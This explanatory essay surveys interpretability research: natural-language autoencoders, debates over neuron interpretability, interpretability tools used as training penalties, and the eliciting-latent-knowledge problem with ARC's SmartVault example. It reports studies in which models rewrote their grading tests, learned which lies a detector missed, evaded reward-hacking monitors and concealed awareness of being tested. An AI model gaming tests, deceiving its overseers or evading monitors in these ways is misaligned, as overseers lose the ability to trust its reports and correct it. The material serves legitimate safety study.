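Anthropic now favours tools that translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Like a sparse autoencoder, the pair learns by compressing and restoring activations, but it uses a written description instead of a dictionary. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and did not say so, and other methods supported this.

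Such a tool has no fixed list of features, which makes it flexible but also means that nobody can rule anything out by going through a list. It describes one activation at a time, on whatever input researchers choose. Training rewards descriptions that allow the activation to be reconstructed accurately, whether or not they are true or readable, so researchers have to check important findings independently. Anthropic bases some of the monitors for its working systems on tools of this kind but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

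The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still pursues the aim of making claims about a whole model, but in a different form. Its researchers want to estimate, from a network's weights, how often the network would do something catastrophic, and then train the network to lower that estimate. The idea is attractive for behaviour too rare to appear in tests because they would not need to observe a catastrophe first. The developer would get a probability without anyone having to read a list of features, but the estimation methods needed to make that probability trustworthy are still a research goal.

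In October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged the turn more directly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the original circuits and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In the best-known example from InceptionV1, a feature for cars appeared to spread into several neurons that detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah had thought this stored the car where later neurons could recover it, but no later neuron reads that combination. The last layer had also been confusing because of the network's architecture, and 99–100% of its neurons were easy to interpret after the architecture was improved, with the same size and training data.

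Cammarata reports similar results for language models. A preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate poles. About 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. On Cammarata's account, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things first responded to one thing and then to others connected with it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

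testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to this and a related Goodfire post, found the work well thought through but noted that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. One of Goodfire's arguments is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raises its prediction error by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies here as well, since a small change in error can stand for a large difference in ability.

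Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the list that Elhage and colleagues wanted is the list of neurons, and researchers don't need a second network to find it. But a model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2–4% of them were unexplained, nobody could check 40,000 to 80,000 of the entries.

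## Using interpretability during training

Developers could use interpretability tools during training, as well as in audits afterwards, so that the results affect the final model. Four of the arguments in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* involve this use. They differ mainly in who reads the tool's output and how directly that output changes the weights.

### Ratings, checks, penalties and early stops

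In process feedback, people who rate a chatbot's answers would, with a good enough tool, also see a readable account of how the model reached each one. They could then give a low rating to a good answer reached for a bad reason. The rest of the training procedure would stay the same. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger quoted this idea from *Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an earlier article that Olah co-wrote. That article argued that people who rate only answers may fail to correct a problem that rarely appears in the situations they rate.

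Informed oversight applies to recursive schemes such as iterated distillation and amplification. In these schemes, a person solves hard problems with the help of several copies of the current model, and developers train a new model to imitate the whole group. The new model then replaces the old one, so a flaw in one model could spread to its successors. Before using the current model in the next step, the overseer would use interpretability tools to check that it is still aligned. Olah's team was working on model diffing, a technique that might make this easier by describing the differences between two models in terms of high-level concepts. An overseer could use it to see what each stretch of training had changed without studying the whole model again.

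Putting a tool in the loss function takes the person out of the process. Developers would add a term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, P(h)$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations, and $P(h)$ is a penalty the tool computes from them, such as a probe's estimate of the probability that the model is lying. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the total, so the tool can influence the weights at every step.

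Developers can intervene on training without including the tool's output in the loss. They inspect the model at intervals, and stop or change the run if they see signs of misalignment. Nanda argued that stopping a run early wastes little compute. If developers could recognise a bad run after a tenth of the training, ten abandoned runs would use about as much compute as one complete run, so they could try many training schemes and random starting points. As with repeated audits, they would still be selecting for models in which the tool finds no signs of misalignment. But choosing among ten runs puts far less optimisation pressure on the tool than training on its output, which adjusts the weights over thousands of steps.

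### When a penalty favours honesty

The main danger, as Olah and his co-authors had themselves pointed out, is that a model trained to look right when inspected with an interpretability tool may learn to fool the people using the tool. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Whether it happens depends on what deception gains and what hiding it costs. Suppose that being deceptive lowers a model's task loss by $g$. If the tool recognises the deception, the model also incurs a penalty of $\lambda p$. If the model has changed enough to escape the tool, it incurs no penalty, but the change raises its task loss by $c$. The honest solution has the lowest total loss only if

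$$\lambda p > g \quad \text{and} \quad c > g$$

Developers can meet the first condition by raising $\lambda$, but the second depends on how hard the tool is to fool, which $\lambda$ does not affect.

Nanda's list included an ambitious and a modest version of the idea. In the ambitious version, a model can't game the tool, so $c$ is in effect infinite. In the modest version, gaming the tool is possible but difficult, which makes training more likely to produce aligned solutions. Nanda later made the modest case more precise in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Gradient descent generally finds the solution that is easiest to reach. The tool has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well on a task, but if an acceptable solution does almost as well, defeating the tool only has to be harder than switching to that solution. The modest version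 therefore suits cases where $g$ is small, such as choosing between two solutions that fit the data about equally well. The regularizers that researchers proposed for eliciting latent knowledge were meant to make this kind of choice.

Hubinger's standard was closer to the ambitious version. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* gives the example of a tool showing that a model cares about gold coins, which developers then train the model against until the tool no longer shows this. If the tool is robust to training, the model is guaranteed to have stopped caring about gold coins. Hubinger thought the best way to achieve this robustness was to understand each change that gradient descent makes, because researchers could then see whether a change had made the model more interpretable or had only exploited a flaw in the tool.

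Hubinger also suggested a small experiment that researchers could already run on copying heads, the attention heads that make a token more likely to appear again. A matrix in each head determines how attending to one token changes the score of every possible next token, and in copying heads this matrix tends to have positive eigenvalues. Researchers would train a small model so that all its heads counted as copying heads by this measure, then study what it had learned. The model might perform its task by copying alone, or it might learn to do other things with heads that still score as copying heads.

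A language with only two tokens is enough to show that a head could do this:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column gives the effect of attending to one token. Both eigenvalues are 1, so the head counts as a copying head by that measure. But attending to the second token raises that token's score by 1 and the first token's by 10, so the head favours the first token whichever one it attends to. A researcher who read the matrix would notice this at once, whereas a penalty based on the eigenvalues would not correct it.

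### Whether a crude deceiver comes first

In 2022, Nanda objected to using interpretability tools in training because penalizing a model's activations would give it feedback on its thoughts. His argument for auditing depended on the model not getting that feedback. Shah preferred using the tools in training because this might stop a deceptive model from developing, while an audit can only reject one.

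Shah's side answered the worry about gaming by arguing that, on the path training takes, a crude deceiver that the tool can catch has to come before one that can fool it. This argument works only if deception starts out crude, the tool recognises it at that stage, and the penalty makes the model more honest instead of better at hiding.

A language model's first attempts at deception may not be crude, because it may already have much of the skill by the time it has a reason to deceive. It learns how people lie and how investigators catch them from its training text, before developers reward it for completing tasks.

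Some evidence on the order of events comes from a simpler kind of misbehaviour, reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests that graded their code. The models tried to do so from the first steps, but most attempts failed because their code could not pass the tests they had written. By about step 10 they were mostly trying to solve the problems honestly. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with tests that any code would pass. The same pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

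Crude cheating came first, as the path argument predicts. But its disappearance did not show that the models were safe. A developer who inspected them only between steps 10 and 25 would have seen mostly honest attempts. The early cheating stopped because it earned no reward, and the models returned to it when honest work earned too little. One of the two models kept solving easier problems honestly and never returned to cheating on them. A penalty that suppresses crude cheating would also leave the incentive to cheat in place.

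### Honesty or evasion

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested the remaining steps directly. Cundy and Gleave built a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. They fitted a lie detector to a language model's activations on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. They assumed that ordinary raters prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector alerts them. They therefore labelled the answers as if an undetected lie were worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and trained a reward model on these labels.

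If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a lie picked at random is worth on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

This is less than the value of the truth whenever $t$ is above one third. A detector that catches 57% of lies should therefore be more than enough to deter a model that lies at random. Yet a model trained with such a detector lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of these passed the detector because the model had learned to tell the kinds of lies it missed. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in only 8% of its answers.

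The training method also mattered. These models wrote several answers to each question, and training reinforced the better-scoring ones, so the models could learn by trial and error which lies the detector missed. When Cundy and Gleave instead used a method that learns from a fixed set of answers, a model trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies ended up lying 15% of the time. Penalizing a model for drifting from an earlier version of itself also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying towards zero, while with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies, in increasingly unnatural language.

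The result complicates Nanda's argument about feedback. Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations, so the model in training could not evade it by changing its own activations, but it still managed to by changing its wording. Many of the lies scored well above honest answers but below the detection threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more honest answers.

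Cundy and Gleave concluded that this kind of training is safest with a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, little exploration, a strong constraint to stay close to a trusted model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. They were unsure whether this would work for much larger models. Detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but those models might need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

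### Probes as penalties and rewards

The formula with $\lambda$ has also been tested directly, on a small scale. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned a language model with a billion parameters on abusive internet comments and added a probe's toxicity score to the loss, with $\lambda = 1$. In one run on 100 prompts, ordinary fine-tuning raised the number of toxic replies from 22 to 38, while fine-tuning with the probe raised it to 35.

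The probe had a larger effect when Wehner and Fritz used it to choose which of the model's answers to prefer. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14%, although using a classifier that read only the text brought it down to 11%. More surprisingly, after training with the probe, new probes could still detect toxicity with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.770 after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggested that training the model to prefer answers by their probe scores may cause it to keep the features that the probe uses. That would be the opposite of what Nanda feared in 2022, but the evidence comes from a single run.

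Larger effects came from reinforcement learning, where the tool's output changes the reward and training does not compute gradients through the tool. *Steering RL Training* (2025), which Nanda helped supervise, used a loophole like Wu and Tang's. Before training, a four-billion-parameter model attempted to hack the tests 0.09% of the time. After training with the loophole open, it hacked them about 79% of the time. When the researchers reduced the reward for every answer a probe flagged, the rate was 0% in all three runs.

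The probe was right only about 80% of the time during this training. It still did better than an artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time, with which hacking took hold in one run of three and averaged 15%. Part of the reason may be the size of the penalty, which equalled the reward $R$ for a correct solution. A hack that the monitor caught then earned no more than an honest failure, but a hack that it missed earned the full reward. If a monitor catches a share $r$ of hacks, and false alarms are left aside, hacking pays less than failing honestly only if the penalty $F$ satisfies

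$$F > \frac{R}{r}$$

If 90% of hacks are caught ($r = 0.9$), the penalty has to be at least 11% larger than the reward. The researchers saw this failure in the run where hacking took hold. The required penalty depends on the share of hacks caught, not on overall accuracy. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85–95% of hacks, and penalizing what it flagged still gave some protection. However, its many false alarms made the trained model noticeably worse at programming.

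Removing flagged answers from training worked less well than penalising them. Even with a perfect monitor, the final model hacked 0.9% of the time, because related habits such as writing its own tests kept spreading. In the runs where hacking took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the run. This suggests that the models learned to evade the monitors, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

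*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a later study with more runs, found clear evidence that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. This held for both probes and language models acting as judges. Monitors that reveal more information during training suppress hacking better, but models also evade them more often. Including easier problems reduced hacking, consistent with Wu and Tang's results. Wong and colleagues used these findings to build better monitors for two other tasks, medical chat and writing biographies, and in some cases brought reward hacking back to its level before training.

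Wu and Tang took the signal from a more general source. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, in which one sentence of each pair described taking an illegitimate shortcut. From 60 of the pairs they computed the average difference in the model's activations. This gave a direction for the concept of a shortcut, which separated hacked from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.97. One version of their method then changed the reward $r$ for each answer to

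$$r' = r - \alpha \max(0, z)$$

where $z$ measures how far the answer's shortcut score is above the average for its group and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. An answer with an unusually low score gets no bonus. A bonus might have taught the model to suppress the signal as a new way to earn reward. Wu and Tang found that the method suppressed hacking more reliably than removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model was writing.

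All these hacks were visible in the code the model wrote, so they don't show that anyone needed to look inside the model. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a probe that detected a hack almost perfectly but added little, because a simple check of the output also caught it. Signals from inside a model should matter more for behaviour that is hard or impossible to check from outside.

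Factual claims are expensive to check. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train a 12-billion-parameter model to retract or correct its doubtful claims. The probes were trained to predict the verdicts of a stronger model with web search. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, while using the stronger model each time would have cost an estimated $344,000. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors before any correction. Another 13 came from the corrections, and 35 from inserting them as the model wrote, which made the rest of its answer more accurate.

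Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model to make evasion harder. After training, the probes worked about as well on the new model's activations as on the copy's. The new model also made almost as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become more cautious. The researchers left open whether longer training would change these results. The same stronger model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so any error it made consistently could appear in both, although the researchers checked many of its verdicts by hand.

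### Keeping a tool in reserve

In 2022, Nanda had doubts about using model internals in training, but he later defended research on it in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Critics called the approach "the most forbidden technique", a name from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Nanda did not know whether developers of the most advanced models should use it, but thought that not finding out would be a clear mistake. Some goals may be easier to specify inside a model than in its behaviour, for instance that it should not act well only because it knows it is being watched.

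*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* makes a different case for the research, based on the human brain. People feel good or bad just from believing that a distant friend is happy or suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to particular activity in the brain's learned model of the world. The essay still accepts the critics' case against straightforward uses of interpretability in training language models.

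The critics want interpretability kept out of training so that it can serve as an independent, held-out test. One of them explained why in the discussion under Nanda's essay. If developers train against bad behaviour, investigators can still look for its causes in the model's written reasoning, and then in its activations. But if developers train against the activations and the warning signs disappear, investigators have no deeper level to examine. The critic also expected companies to adopt any technique that seemed to work unless somebody had already shown that it taught models to hide such signs.

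Nanda replied that a model's internals offer many possible tests, and that breaking one kind of probe might leave others working. He was more worried about training that refits the probe every hundred steps or so. This would probably work better, but it could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stays frozen during training, researchers can probably fit a new one afterwards, as Wehner and Fritz did. Another commenter expected reinforcement learning to be more dangerous than training through a probe's gradients, because a model that learns by trial might find ways of thinking that escape many probes at once. Nanda thought the reverse was more likely but said nobody knew yet.

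He also questioned how much the critics would gain by keeping interpretability out of training. He did not trust any existing lie detector. He regarded the interpretability work in Anthropic's published safety assessments as experimental, and believed that no release decision depended on it.

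## Reading off what a model knows: the problem posed in 2021

A lie detector learns from examples that people have labelled true or false, and people can only label what they can check. In December 2021, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asked how developers could get a model to report everything it knows, including things that people can't check. The report set out ARC's research approach, and the problem became known as ELK, after the report's title. One suggested solution was Nanda's 19th argument, about rewarding models whose behaviour has a short explanation.

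### The diamond and the camera

The report's main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so an AI operates it. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted video would get the highest rating.

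The ratings depend only on the video. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks the same as if the diamond were safe. A plan that only makes the video look right can therefore score as high as one that protects the diamond, and the search may find it first if real protection is difficult. More cameras would expose simple tricks, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might fool those too, and because developers would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

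But the predictor must represent the trick somehow. It correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the thief has left, and it could not do this reliably without taking the tampering into account. To extract this latent knowledge, developers would add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions in ordinary language. If they ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and the reporter answers no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

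The report does not formally define knowledge and covers only questions with a clear answer. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced it, Cotra explained that the theft could use a method humans cannot understand, as long as they could understand the result, a missing diamond. Charlie Steiner objected there that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, and that optimisation might find the cases where this matters. Christiano and colleagues accepted that borderline cases exist, but set them aside because every method they had examined also failed on clear ones.

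### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy questions. Developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy enough for people to see what happened. They would train the reporter on people's answers and hope that it also answered harder questions honestly. That hope is plausible because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and the reporter only has to put it into words.

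To show how this could fail, the report models both the predictor and a person as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities for each dependence. Inference means working out the likely values of unobserved variables from the observed ones. The two nets may use different variables to describe the world. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space.

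A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. In this example, it goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and reports which of the person's categories its location belongs to. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
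|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it after clumsily covering the lens | No | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | No | Yes | No |

The reporters disagree only in the last row. Adding such cases to the training data would make things worse, because people would label them "yes". Both reporters have the same loss on everything that people can label correctly, so no amount of that data can determine which one training produces.

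If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator can reproduce them and score better than an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues considered how to collect a billion labels without a single error, and thought it might be possible with enough care. They were more worried that the two would score equally well even if the labels were perfect.

The name "human simulator" can be misleading because, as *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out, such a reporter need not have the goal of pleasing anyone. It works out the answers itself, much as a person would, so it can't answer questions that are too hard for people. A reporter that reasoned in some other way, but also didn't use the predictor's conclusions, would have a similar limit. Developers need a reporter with the right internal structure, but its answers in training don't reveal whether it has that structure.

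### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game with two roles. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder can then try to show that the situation is impossible or that the training would still produce a good reporter. If the builder can't show either, the builder needs a new proposal.

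The breaker's situation doesn't have to be likely. For example, the breaker can suppose that the model is a tidy Bayes net. Nobody expects this of a real network, but one could work that way in part, and a method that fails in this simple case is unlikely to work in a messier one. But the breaker must show that the reporter's answer is clearly wrong, and that the model understands the question and has the information to answer it correctly.

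Christiano had described the same approach earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*. In one of its examples, the counterexample is a story in which an AI predicts the world by simulating it in terms of atoms. This counterexample fails because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. But a revised story avoids this problem and still works as a counterexample. In it, the AI's concepts are only somewhat lower-level than people's, or simpler but alien.

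"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives two reasons for such a strict standard. A method that works for AI of human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another, and researchers can test an idea on paper much faster than in an experiment. The drawback is that one far-fetched situation can rule out a method that would have worked on every model anyone builds.

They first tried to break the tie with better data. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. A human operator secretly exploits number 9 and labels the result, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training. But a reporter that checks all one hundred weaknesses gets it right, even though it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

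The builder next proposed using AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker replied that gradient descent might acquire some knowledge with far less computation than anything resembling human science, so training the assistants could take much more computation than training the predictor. The builder then suggested searching directly for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and having them adopt it. But that model might have no variable for diamonds, in which case people could not use it to tell whether the diamond was safe.

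### Penalties that look at the reporter itself

Christiano and colleagues concluded that they also had to consider how the reporter computes its answers. They proposed regularizers, which add a penalty to the loss based on some property of the reporter, much as an interpretability tool can be used to add one. With perfect labels, both reporters have the same loss on their answers, so training should favour whichever has the smaller penalty. Giving a badly chosen regularizer more weight doesn't help, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

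**Complexity.** One proposal is to penalize complicated reporters, for instance by the size of their weights. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, whereas a translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. This can fail if the predictor is very large, because the translator can get more complex as the predictor's concepts get further from ours, while the human simulator stays the same size. The penalty can then favor the human simulator.

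The report works through this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by three fixed rules. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. The predictor tracks every cell. To recognise an object, the translator needs its exact pattern, whose description grows in proportion to the number of cells in it. The rules people use to predict the objects' behaviour grow more slowly, so if the objects are large enough, the human simulator is a simpler reporter than the translator.

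**Computation time.** A human simulator has to reason about the whole scene to answer even one question, while a translator might only have to look up the answer. But looking it up also takes longer in a larger predictor. Suppose that simulating a person always takes a million operations, and that translating takes ten for each of the predictor's $n$ nodes:

$$C_{\text{simulate}} = 1{,}000{,}000, \qquad C_{\text{translate}} = 10n$$

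With 10,000 nodes, translation takes 100,000 operations, a tenth as many as simulation. The two take the same number at 100,000 nodes. At a million nodes, translation takes 10 million operations, ten times as many as simulation, so the penalty that favoured the honest reporter now favours the one that simulates. For the predictor with $10^{13}$ nodes mentioned in the report, translation would take 100 million times as many operations as simulation at these rates.

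The fixed million is the weak point of this example. If the training questions were hard enough, a simulator would have to do more and more reasoning to answer them correctly, whereas a translator could reuse reasoning that the predictor had already done. Such questions are hard to find. Working out the contents of an encrypted message is very hard, for example, but the predictor probably couldn't do it either, and then the translator would have no reasoning to reuse. Christiano and colleagues thought that a clever set of questions might still give the translator a lasting advantage, and they considered this approach more promising than their earlier attempts.

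**Dependence on late variables.** The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes. A translator should be able to answer from earlier results, so the penalty could include all the computation needed to produce the activations that a reporter reads. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator needs the rest of the video, because the rip changes what a person would believe.

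In some cases, however, it becomes clear what people will believe before it becomes clear what is true. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, it is certain that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. This shortcut would do well under the penalty but would conceal the theft.

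**Working with many predictors.** A translator depends on the details of one predictor. It might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would be meaningless in a predictor with a different layout. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues suggested a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter works with. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this penalty to testing a Chinese translator with a recording that is secretly in Japanese. If the translator confidently translates it, they are probably making things up.

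A bad reporter could pass by memorising what the right predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. It would then work with only one predictor, the best possible result under this penalty. The reporter would have to store a lot of information if the predictor takes a lot of information to describe. But a predictor based on physics might apply the same few laws to an enormous number of atoms. Its description would be short enough to memorise, and it would still have enough nodes for the penalties on complexity and time to fail.

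A human simulator treats each case separately, so inconsistencies between its answers across many cases might expose it. For example, it might report tampering in one case but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering was harder to see.

A subtler check uses correlations. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it, and some plans access computer memory in a pattern that helps corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People can see the pattern but don't know what it does, and think tampering has only a 1% chance. When the diamond looks safe, a human simulator therefore treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely.

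Across all these plans, it gives each explanation a probability of about 25%. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives them probabilities of 49% and 1% and reports both about 0.5% of the time, as expected for independent events. Developers could penalize a reporter whose answers show an unexplained negative correlation.

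The breaker replied that a reporter could start from a human simulation and adjust its answers until the suspicious correlation disappeared. To adjust them in the right direction, the reporter would need information about where people's expectations are wrong. A model much smaller than the predictor might be enough to supply this information, although getting it seems to require running the predictor many times. In the report's example, the smaller model is twice the size of the human model, and the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model. Christiano and colleagues called their argument for this counterexample "very far from watertight".

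They thought that combinations of these penalties might still work, and had a practical approach for urgent use. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails will most likely give the answer a person would give, so a single report of tampering deserves attention even if the other reporters give no such warning. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms.

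Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In April 2022, Xu still thought a full solution was plausible, with about a one-in-three chance, according to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*. The same article quotes a more basic objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected AI to gain abilities suddenly. A reporter that had kept up with the model until then might stop understanding its concepts just when they became dangerous. If it did keep up, it would itself be a very capable system, and developers would need another way to keep it honest.

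### Where interpretability comes in

Near its end, the report discusses whether interpretability could solve the problem more directly. If researchers understood how the predictor worked, they could read what it knows from its activations instead of training a reporter.

In the easiest case, a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room. Researchers could find it by checking neurons by hand, or developers could find it by fine-tuning a reporter with a penalty for reading many neurons. Either method might instead find a neuron for whether a person *thinks* the diamond is there, which would match all the same labels. Christiano and colleagues thought researchers might rule this out by looking at how the neuron relates to others. For instance, a neuron for the diamond should help determine the predicted video, while a neuron for a viewer's belief should depend on that video.

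The problem is hard when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's activations. Suppose researchers find a formula that combines a million activations and gives the right answer in every case people can check. The formula might track the diamond. Or it might take the activations that encode the video and compute from them what a viewer would conclude. The researchers would then have built a human simulator and mistaken it for an interpretation of the network.

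The report warns that interpreters can easily "make up" the structure they are looking for in these cases, and that in the worst case, identifying the concept is more complex than the predictor itself. Later results from Méloux and colleagues on random networks are a practical reason to take this warning seriously.

Researchers would therefore need rules for choosing between interpretations. They might check whether interpretations of different parts of the network are consistent, and judge which ones are least likely to involve a concept invented from scratch. These rules would serve the same purpose as the regularizers. If researchers could state them completely, they could use them as a loss function to train a reporter, or as instructions for an automated interpreter. Either would be a plausible solution to ELK. Without such rules, nobody would know whether methods that had worked so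 far would also work on more powerful models.

This is why Christiano and colleagues considered interpretability and fine-tuning "extremely closely related" here. In both, researchers look for a function that turns activations into answers, and they have to distinguish the right one from others that fit the same labels. Looking inside the network provides more evidence for that choice, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh it.

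Earlier in the report, Christiano and colleagues make a more hopeful comparison. Suppose that aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the program. Working out the universe's rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the program, we might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years. The right match might even be obvious once we found it. Christiano and colleagues did not dismiss this hope, but they wanted to be able to say *how* people would recognise the right match for any predictor.

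Most interpretability researchers instead study how existing networks store knowledge and try to extend their methods as models grow. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 were useful evidence even though another network might recognise curves in a completely different way. In ARC's game, one such network would be enough to rule out a method.

*My research methodology* gives a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from such successes. A larger and messier model is more likely to contain *some* neurons that are easy to understand, but less likely to be understandable in *every* part. This makes best-case questions easier to answer and worst-case questions harder.

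The worst-case argument doesn't show that interpretability will fail on the models developers actually build. The report lists interpretability among the ways ELK might turn out to be easy in practice, and Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. In *Returning to ARC*, written on resuming the leadership of ARC in 2026, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals now depend on automatically finding mechanistic explanations of how trained networks behave.

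## The 2022 prize proposals and the work that followed

Early in 2022, soon after the ELK report came out, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator over the human simulator. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to describe a method that survived every counterexample ARC had published so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. The method did not have to solve ELK. Any such proposal earned $5,000, and a sufficiently promising new idea could earn $50,000. ARC warned that better training data would probably not be enough, and that entrants would have to "open up the black box" and add a term to the loss that depends on the model's structure.

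In the first round, eight people shared $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC received 197 proposals in total. Its *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800.

ARC awarded prizes to proposals that it could defeat only by assuming something new and more pessimistic about the world, so a prize did not mean that a method worked. ARC had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries. Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the entries would converge.

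### Restricting what the reporter can read

Several entrants proposed limiting which activations the reporter reads, since only the human simulator needs information about what the video will show. In one version, developers train another model to reconstruct the video from the same activations and penalize the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds.

If the reporter can select which activations to read for each question, this fails in much the same way as the report's penalty on late variables, because the reporter can need fewer activations to determine what a person will believe than to determine what is true. Developers could instead assign a fixed set of activations to each question, but the predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place. It might store a list of sentences about the world in some internal language, and the position of the sentence about the diamond could depend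 on what the predictor had detected first.

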